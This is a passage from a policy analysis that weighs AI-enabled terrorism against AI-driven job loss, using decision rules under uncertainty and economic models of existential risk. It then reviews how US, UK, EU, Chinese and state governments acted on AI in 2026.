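| Small public wealth fund | Pays very little by 2031, but can grow | Modest financial risk |
| Universal basic income | Reaches everyone | Over $5 trillion a year |

### Benefits that start automatically

A government that waits for clear evidence can choose measures that fit the problem, but it may act too late. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the debate about helping workers hurt by Chinese imports took place after the damage had become entrenched. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now. But acting now can be expensive if the shock never comes.

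A trigger avoids much of this dilemma. Legislators agree in advance on an observable threshold at which payments begin, so they can vote for the same law even if they disagree about the probability of a shock. Those who think mass unemployment very unlikely expect the law to cost little, and those who fear it get help that doesn't depend on a vote during a crisis. The extra benefits also arrive when jobs are scarce and moral hazard does the least harm.

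The United States already has a trigger of this kind. Since 1970, its Extended Benefits programme has added weeks of unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high and rising. Its basic trigger counts only people who are receiving regular benefits, so it can stay off when many have used theirs up or never qualified. A better design would use the national household survey:

| Part | Rule |
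|---|---|
| Indicators | Three-month averages of the unemployment rate and of the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job |
| Threshold | Unemployment rises at least 1 point above its lowest level of the past 12 months, or the employment share falls at least 1 point below its highest |
| Payment | 26 more weeks of unemployment insurance; half of the pay gap for two years for people who take a lower-paid job; $250 a week for up to 26 weeks for people under 25 in a scheme to find a first job |
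| End date | New claims stop once both indicators have stayed within half a point of their earlier levels for three months, or after 36 months |

In the abrupt scenario, unemployment rises from today's 4.0% by about 0.25 points a month. Payments would start after five months, when the rate reached 5.25%, more than a year and a half before it reached 10%. The employment share is included to detect a shock in which many people stop looking for work.

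Unemployment has risen by a full point in every US recession since 1970, about once every seven years, so the payments would also start in recessions unrelated to AI. That makes the programme more expensive, but no official has to establish why anyone lost a job. The table gives a rough cost, using invented numbers of claimants.

| Payment per person | Abrupt shock | Ordinary recession | Permanent version, normal year |
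|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weeks: $15,000 | 10 million people, $150 billion | 4 million, $60 billion | 1 million, $15 billion |
| Pay supplement: $15,000 | 5 million, $75 billion | 2 million, $30 billion | 1 million, $15 billion |
| First-job allowance: $6,500 | 2 million, $13 billion | 1 million, $6.5 billion | 500,000, $3.3 billion |
| Total | $238 billion | $97 billion | $33 billion |

With an ordinary recession every seven years, the programme would average about $14 billion a year, less than half the cost of the permanent version. Most of this money moves from taxpayers to unemployed people, so it isn't a loss to the country in the way a destroyed building is. The real losses come from slower job searches and the taxes that eventually pay for the benefits. In a slump, the payments also keep some shops and restaurants in business, which prevents further layoffs.

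The design would miss a slow decline in hiring. AI may have been reducing young people's chances of an office job since about 2024, but neither indicator has moved by close to a full point. Lowering the threshold would trigger payments during ordinary fluctuations, so graduates shut out of their first jobs need a separate measure, such as training tied to vacancies.

### If the work does not return

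Temporary help is designed for people who will have jobs to go back to. Feigenbaum and Gross found that when American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations ten years later or had stopped working. Employment eventually recovered in places hurt by Chinese imports, but mostly because new people moved there or started working. Few of the workers who had lost their jobs benefited. For workers like these, another 26 weeks of benefits only postpones the fall in income.

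Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a similar distinction. For 10% unemployment, the company mainly proposes expanded unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it expects governments to need lasting income replacement and new sources of tax revenue, though it says it is less certain what would work.

People who lose their jobs also lose more than income. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. In that survey, 39% chose a public job for anyone who wanted one, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and older people, because many families need this care and some of the work requires little training. A government could expand such a programme during a long slump and shrink it if private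 employers started hiring again.

Five months into a shock, nobody will be able to tell whether the jobs are coming back. The law could therefore set a second threshold at 24 months. If the extra benefits were still running then, officials would have to publish costed plans for a negative income tax and public jobs, and Congress would have to vote on them. That would leave a year to set up a replacement before the temporary benefits closed to new claims.

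## Ranking the two when the probabilities are disputed

Legislators can pass a trigger law without agreeing on probabilities, but dividing a fixed budget is harder, because money spent on one harm isn't available for the other. Economists call it **deep uncertainty** when informed people can't agree on the probabilities. They have several rules for making decisions under it, and these can lead to different choices.

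### One budget and three rules

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend before the end of 2031. Spending it all on preventing a large attack would halve a $130 billion loss, saving $65 billion. Spending it all on jobs would cut a $500 billion loss from abrupt unemployment by a fifth, saving $100 billion. Splitting the money evenly would save half as much on each. These numbers are invented, though $130 billion is roughly the official value of 10,000 lives.

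| Savings, in billions | Attack only | Unemployment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the attack | $65 | $0 | $65 |
| All on jobs | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Split | $32.5 | $50 | $82.5 |

**Expected value** multiplies each saving by its probability. The attack measure ranks higher if 65 × the chance of an attack is more than 100 × the chance of the unemployment shock, so the attack has to be over 1.54 times as likely (100/65). Only this ratio matters, which helps when nobody trusts the individual probabilities. At the upper end of the historical estimate, an attack that kills 10,000 Americans has about a 0.1% chance in five years. Someone who accepts that figure should choose the jobs measure unless they put the chance of the unemployment shock below about 1 in 1,500.

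In this example, the split has the highest expected value only in a tie. Real measures usually have diminishing returns, so the first dollars spent on each harm do the most good and some splitting makes sense.

**Maximin** means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, regardless of probabilities. The worst case is that both harms happen, at a cost of $630 billion. Spending everything on jobs reduces that to $530 billion, the lowest of the three options, so maximin favours jobs. The result would be the same even if the attack were a thousand times as likely as the shock, which is a good reason not to use maximin everywhere.

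**Minimax regret** means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much more the best choice in hindsight would have saved. A government that spends everything on jobs and then suffers an attack could have saved $65 billion more. One that spends everything against the attack could have a regret of $100 billion. The split's largest regret is $50 billion, the lowest of the three. If the government could divide the money in any proportion, it could lower its largest regret to about $39 billion by spending 39% against the attack.

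Minimax regret is attractive to a government that fears being badly wrong. But the rule gives an extremely unlikely outcome as much weight as a likely one, and adding a third option can change how it ranks the first two.

Now suppose the attack could be ten times worse, at $1.3 trillion, and the measure would still prevent half of the loss.

| Rule | Attack costs $130 billion | Attack costs $1.3 trillion |
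|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Attack measure if the attack is over 1.54 times as likely | Attack measure if the attack is over 0.154 times as likely |
| Maximin | Jobs | Attack measure |
| Minimax regret | Split | Attack measure |

The size of the attack changes the answer under every rule, so two officials who seem to disagree about rules may instead be assuming attacks of different sizes. An official who is unsure of the size can average over the possible sizes. With a one-in-ten chance of the larger loss, the attack measure saves $123.5 billion on average and the threshold is 0.81. More than half of that saving comes from the one-in-ten case.

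### How much weight the tail deserves

The economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme case of this problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. He showed that if extreme outcomes are likely enough, and people are averse enough to extreme losses, the expected loss is infinite. He called this the "dismal theorem".

The power law for terrorist attacks shows how this can happen. Attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in deaths adds only 40% as much expected harm as the step before (10/25), and the total is finite. But if people consider an attack with ten times the deaths thirty times as bad, each step adds 20% more than the last (30/25), and the total grows for as long as the analyst adds steps.

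William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People would have to be willing to pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but they accept small risks of death every time they drive. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinity disappears if the possible loss has a ceiling. Weitzman's reasoning would also apply to asteroids and pandemics, and a government can't spend everything on each of them. Martin and Pindyck later showed that several measures against catastrophes can each pass a cost-benefit test alone even though adopting them all would be a mistake, because each leaves less money for the rest.

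The critics are right that the infinity is an artefact, since an attack can't kill more people than are alive. But the choice of ceiling can still matter a lot. For attacks that kill at least ten people, raising the ceiling from 10,000 deaths to a million doubles the expected harm in the example with extra aversion, but adds only 6% without that aversion. The historical record therefore doesn't justify putting terrorism first because of its tail alone, unless we are strongly averse to very large attacks or have reason to think AI makes them more common.

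Unemployment has a tail too. If displaced workers never found comparable jobs, the loss could be several times $500 billion.

### When to plan for the worst

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should prevent any activity that might cause serious harm. Precautions can also cause harm, so the principle can forbid every option. A rule that holds back an AI model might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a cancer treatment.

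Sunstein defends a narrower version for catastrophes, which amounts to using maximin in limited circumstances. Maximin makes most sense when regulators can't assign probabilities, when one option's worst case is far worse than the others', and when avoiding that outcome doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger.

Screening DNA orders fits these conditions well, because it addresses a possible pandemic and burdens few customers. Banning the release of all capable open-weight models probably fails on cost. Extra unemployment benefits with a trigger do well on cost, but it is easier to assign a probability to unemployment than to an engineered pandemic, so there is less reason to abandon expected value. Sunstein's version is therefore better for choosing individual measures than for deciding which harm should come first.

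Anyone who applies it also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) cite Sunstein's warning that vivid examples and political attention can distort regulators' priorities. That distortion would give terrorism priority over a gradual loss of jobs.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision even when going ahead looks worthwhile. The delay has value if the decision-maker will learn something useful in the meantime.

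Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring users $1 billion a year for five years but have a 2% chance of leading to a $130 billion attack. Releasing it now would be worth $5 billion − $2.6 billion, or $2.4 billion on average. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, the developer could release it only if it was safe. Waiting would be worth 98% × $4 billion, or about $3.9 billion on average.

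The advantage of waiting depends on how well the tests detect danger. If they detect it only half the time, waiting is worth about $2.7 billion, slightly more than releasing now. If they reveal nothing, waiting is worth $1.4 billion, and the developer has wasted a year. So the argument for waiting until we know more is weak unless someone is doing research that could change the decision.

Delay can also let a problem grow. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments learn a technology's effects only after its course has become hard to change. Lost earnings can be irreversible too, so holding back dangerous model weights and passing a trigger law now are consistent policies. Developers can still release the weights later, and legislators can repeal the law.

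### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that gets richer by using AI but might be destroyed by it. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption c, is v(c). One more year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is no more than g, so society should stop at the level of consumption c* where:

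v(c*) = g/δ

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10, and people should keep using AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and they should stop at once. Jones invented both risks to show how much the answer depends on them.

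The best choice also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is set by a parameter, γ. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ = 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the 4% chance of extinction has already been taken.

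In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people soon have most of what money can give them. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, which could make accepting even a modest risk today a bad choice.

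Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on safety. At the best level of spending:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the best amount to spend is 1.8% of GDP. In the full model, the central estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The average over 10 million runs with different assumptions is 8.1%, but in a third of the runs the best amount is zero, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

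These sums exclude future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government can't defend such spending by appealing to the interests of distant generations, because that argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

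A government cannot use any of this to decide how much to spend on the two harms here. If Jones's central estimate of the risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the best spending falls to zero. An attack certain to kill 10,000 Americans would be a risk of about 0.003% per person, more than thirty times smaller than 0.1%. Preventing such an attack would still be worth something. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the avoidable risk, so $500 million removes about 0.001% of it. A cheap, specific measure such as DNA screening could remove a far larger share of the risk of an attack.

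The model suits unemployment even less, because it represents everyone by one average person. A $500 billion loss shared equally would cost each American about $1,500, a small dip in consumption. If five million displaced workers bore all of it, each would lose $100,000.

### Joining scenario writers to insurers

All of these methods need a list of what could happen, and AI may cause harms that nobody has listed. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. They want governments, firms or non-profits to keep imagining new catastrophes and to have people with underwriting experience quantify them.

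One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with actors, places and a sequence of events. A separate group of underwriters, who also learn from real events, estimates the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause. The organisation in charge combines these estimates with those for observed events, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts again with a new story. The US Treasury already does part of this by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack.

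An analyst who skips this work will still think of some catastrophes by chance. If that happens with probability π, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

For example, if catastrophes would cost an average of $1 billion a year in total, and the analyst thinks of only those that account for 40% of that cost, the estimate is $600 million a year too low.

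Separating the two teams is the most useful part of the proposal. Someone who has spent a month writing a gripping story is likely to overestimate how likely it is, and an underwriter who had no part in writing it can call it nearly impossible. A good story also includes at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, which helps officials estimate how much a measure would achieve.

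Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the estimated loss from an event that never happens. Underwriters could reduce this problem by also forecasting smaller, more frequent events, which would show others how accurate their forecasts are. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may prefer dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events, that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and that catastrophes may come in clusters, although the model treats them as independent.

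The method would work better for attacks than for most job loss. It covers sudden jumps in losses, such as an abrupt rise in unemployment, and deliberately leaves out slow changes, such as a steady decline in hiring. A government that relied on it alone would collect many more scenarios about terrorism than about job loss, and might mistake the longer list for evidence that terrorism is the greater danger.

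### Resilience and its critics

Policymakers can also respond to disputed probabilities by reducing the damage from whatever happens. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

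They also expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. That leaves time to adapt institutions. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They accept that slowing change can provide more time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

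Resilience measures are appealing in this comparison because many of them, like unemployment insurance, help whatever role AI plays. A hospital that can handle an outbreak is useful whether the source is a terrorist, an accident or an animal.

The claim that resilience is neglected may already be slightly out of date. According to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". But committing money doesn't complete the defences, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can guard against the risks.

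Those who put prevention first doubt that there is enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI resembles electricity and the internet more than a separate species. In reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes of a different order and that governance and alignment research is extremely urgent. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is unsure whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will give them. By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments towards a slowdown. Experts assess these commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

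The case for delaying the release of dangerous models is strongest for harms that society can't absorb. Better hospitals would save some people in an engineered pandemic, but many would die before the defences worked. If a dangerous open-weight model were released in two years and good defences took five, society would be exposed for three years. Delaying the release by a year would cut that to two.

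The two camps disagree partly about how long prevention can keep a dangerous capability scarce. If it can do so for only a few months, most of the effort should go into resilience. If it can do so for several years, prevention is much more valuable, especially against pandemics. The camps have less to argue about on unemployment, because most of the useful measures are already forms of resilience.

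### Does job loss lead to violence?

The two harms may not be independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) emphasises that AI changes how existing risks interact. Faster AI progress could raise the chance of both an attack and an unemployment shock. If it doubled both, the ratio used in the expected-value comparison would stay the same, so two people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on the ranking.

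An attack could also put people out of work. US unemployment rose from 5.0% in September 2001 to 5.7% in December, but a recession had begun in March, so the attacks caused only part of the increase.

The more common argument is that people who lose their jobs to AI will turn to political violence. Some evidence supports a link between unemployment and extremism. Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller compared German states over time and found more right-wing extremist crime where unemployment was higher, though the link was much stronger for non-violent crimes. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied elections in 20 countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties gained substantially after financial crises, but not after ordinary recessions. That finding is relevant to an abrupt shock such as rapid job loss, but it concerns votes, and very few people who vote for extreme parties commit violence.

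Other studies suggest the opposite. Krueger and Malečková found that Hezbollah fighters who died in the 1980s and early 1990s were slightly less likely to be poor than other Lebanese people, and were better educated. Berman and colleagues found fewer insurgent attacks on government and allied forces in the parts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines where unemployment was higher. One possible reason is that poor people will sell information about insurgents more cheaply.

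The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in Liberia, where Blattman and Annan evaluated a programme that offered farm training and supplies to randomly chosen former fighters. Participants spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. The experiment shows that a livelihood can draw former fighters away from violence when recruiters are offering them money. The finding may not apply to someone in a very different position, such as a laid-off American insurance clerk.

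These studies make it plausible that a severe slump would increase extremism, but they give little reason to expect a large rise in terrorism. None of them examined workers displaced by software, who might put more blame on particular companies than people hurt by an ordinary recession do.

Even if unemployment strongly increased terrorism, this would add little to the estimated harm from job loss. Suppose the shock raised American terrorism deaths by half for three years, from a baseline of 80 a year. The 120 additional deaths would be valued at about $1.6 billion, or 0.3% of the $500 billion loss in the budget example. The link could change the ranking only if unemployment made very large attacks much more likely or led to violence on the scale of a civil conflict. The studies of ordinary slumps in rich countries don't show either of these effects.

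## What governments have decided so far

A government's laws, spending and institutions are better evidence of how it weighs the two harms than its speeches, which commit it to little. But this evidence can also mislead, because ministers may act first on whichever harm is easier to address, and because new spending labelled "AI" is a small addition to existing police budgets and unemployment benefits.

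### The American access order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

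The order addresses hacking more than terrorism. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on bombs. It also does nothing about unemployment, and the only jobs it promotes are for federal cybersecurity specialists.

The AI industry weakened the order before Trump signed it. In May, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the May draft as nearly identical to the final version. One difference was that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

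### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version. The models became available again on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

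OpenAI also limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved organisations. It hadn't originally planned to restrict access, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company complied with the government's request but said such vetting shouldn't become the norm.

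According to Just Security, the president can't create a licensing system without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. Export-control law gave officials a power they could use immediately, but Congress wrote it to control what foreigners can obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan worked for Trump's opponents, but his complaint seems fair, because nobody outside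 the process can compare a model with a secret threshold.

The withdrawal may not have been very expensive. In the earlier hypothetical example, holding back one company's new model cost its customers $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, 19 days would cost about $130 million. Lowering the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth slightly more. But a pause reduces the risk by that much only if officials or the company use it to find and fix something. If the company released the same model with the same safeguards 19 days later, the pause achieved very little.

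### Washington's record on jobs

The federal government did nothing comparable about job loss in the same months. Darrell West, a Brookings researcher, said the Trump administration had cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*).

Senator Elizabeth Warren called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock. Trump was preparing to talk with the leaders of AI companies about the government taking stakes in them. All of these were still proposals in June, and they mostly concern who gets the gains from AI, so workers who lose their jobs would still have to rely on ordinary unemployment insurance.

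Judging by these decisions, the US government gives far more weight to security, mainly computer security, than to jobs. The House has passed a bill requiring yearly assessments of terrorists' use of AI, but the Senate has not.

### British money

Britain's October 2026 Budget is easier to interpret because the government gave spending figures for its priorities. The table lists new spending announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

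| Purpose | New money |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| AI-powered cyber defences | £60 million |
| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year |

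The four security items total £415 million. A new AI Economics Institute does the jobs research, and it got £23 million in total, according to UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a minister's written answer. The security spending is about 18 times as large.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. The £23 million may fund a lot of work, because economists need salaries and data rather than the laboratory that biologists need. The data are worth paying for, since a witness told a Commons committee that "we lack the data to track these trends in real time", according to UK Parliament. The table also leaves out the government's offer of free AI training to every adult, which aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. And if unemployment rose sharply, spending on benefits would rise with it, without any mention of AI in the Budget.

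Andrew Western, the minister who gave the written answer, said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". If he's right, it is reasonable to pay for research now and larger measures later, provided someone has decided what evidence would trigger the larger measures.

### Burnham and Kendall

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

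Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then proposed four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
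- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Terrorism comes under the last principle, and none of the principles covers unemployment. Burnham's main worry is a third danger, that AI will start improving itself without human direction. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has suggested that he is worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

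The principles don't bind anyone yet. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on the principles. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. The government's nearest step towards binding rules is a cybersecurity bill. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on firms that cut corners, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

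Burnham's most recent evidence was also about cyberattacks. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent target was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, though the investigation wasn't finished. If the department's computers fail during a slump, unemployed people don't get their benefits, so some of the money for cyber defence also protects people who lose their jobs.

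Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary earlier in the year, published the essay *Prepare or decline* on the same day. Kendall (2026) argues that public debate has focused on existential risks but that jobs are "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern". She writes that some jobs will decline and others will disappear.

Calling job loss "more immediate" is easy to defend, because AI has probably already reduced hiring for junior office jobs, while nobody has used it to kill 10,000 people. Whether job loss is also more pressing depends on what a government could achieve by acting this year. Kendall's own priorities are less clear than the quoted sentence implies. Her essay begins with human control of AI, then calls support for British AI companies "the next most pressing issue", and discusses jobs after that.

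Darren Jones, another former Cabinet minister, has warned that automation could reduce tax revenue and increase welfare costs if jobs disappear faster than new ones appear (*Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, International Business Times UK, 2026). So far the Budget reflects Burnham's concerns much more than theirs.

### Europe's timetable and China's plans

The EU has put its rules for the most advanced AI models ahead of protections for workers whom AI assesses. The AI Act's duties for developers of those models have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed until December 2027 most duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or manages workers, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which took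 effect on December 2, 2026. The EU has no comparable protection for workers whom AI replaces, since neither the advanced-model duties nor the high-risk duties would stop an insurer from replacing clerks with software.

China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to the news site Ifeng. In the same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both statements suggest that AI safety is becoming a higher priority in China, but neither is a law or shows how China would trade safety against jobs.

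### What state committees wrote about

American states have mostly studied AI before regulating it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees on AI and that 18 of them had published reports. The researchers scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. A report got 0 for leaving a subject out, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion, so the highest possible total for each subject across the 18 reports was 36.

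| Area | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | 30 | 21 |
| Health | 23 | 17 |

In agriculture, the reports described benefits and no risks. Across all nine areas, the gap between benefits and risks was far too large to be due to chance.

The reports also reverse the federal order of concerns. Eight of the 18 (44%) mentioned rising inequality or worse jobs, but only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. (The study gives the second figure as 16% in a table and 13% in the text, but only 16% fits a whole number of reports.) In the research literature that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison, 57% of documents mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 41% mentioned rising inequality or worse jobs.

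One likely reason is that states run schools, job centres and benefit offices, while the federal government handles most terrorism and weapons issues. The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. Of the 35 outside participants New Jersey's committee heard from, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups, which could help explain the enthusiasm about AI's benefits.

The reports are weak evidence of what states decide, though. Most date from 2023 to 2025, before the current models, and they often recommended AI literacy, more data collection or another committee. California and New York passed binding laws on catastrophic risk even though few state committees discussed it.

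### What the polls asked

Respondents to the polls below weren't asked to choose between the harms, so the results don't show which one the public wants put first. The AP-NORC result comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Our World in Data reports the Quinnipiac result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and Garekar reports the two results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

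| Poll of Americans | What it asked about, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| Annenberg, February 2026 | Whether AI will have a positive impact on the country over the next decade | 17% yes |
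| Annenberg, February 2026 | How much the government has done to regulate AI | Nearly two-thirds said too little |

About three-quarters of Americans also fear job losses from AI, according to surveys that Brookings reviewed. That is close to the 73% who are concerned about human survival, but we can infer little about people's priorities from the similarity. A person who is slightly uneasy about extinction and terrified of losing her job would count equally in both figures. Concern about human survival also covers much more than terrorism, and an attack that killed 10,000 people wouldn't threaten human survival.

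A more useful poll question would give people a budget, for example by asking how they would divide $100 between preventing attacks that use AI and helping people who lose their jobs to it. Half the sample should see the two options in the opposite order, because people tend to favour whichever they read first.

The polls do show broad support for doing more. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little. A politician could therefore act on either harm without going against public opinion.

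### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some AI companies also want binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, and would include:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
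- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. The measures all deal with dangerous models. Only the wait would do much about job loss, because it would give workers and employers slightly longer to adjust. The power to block training would go well beyond the June order because it would let officials stop a model before it exists.

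Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by putting competitors at a disadvantage. If assessments and testing cost a company $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September call, as did Elon Musk. Their support could mean that even rivals see the danger, or that the largest companies all expect to benefit from the same rules.

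The wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would hold back whoever has a much stronger model, which at the moment often means Anthropic, while companies further behind could keep catching up. The other measures could also spare small companies. If the duties began only when a model passed a capability threshold set by independent officials, a start-up with a harmless model would have no compliance costs. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress exempted nobody or let the largest companies set the threshold. In either case, Anthropic's motives don't show whether the plan would reduce the risk.

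### Why binding powers came first for security

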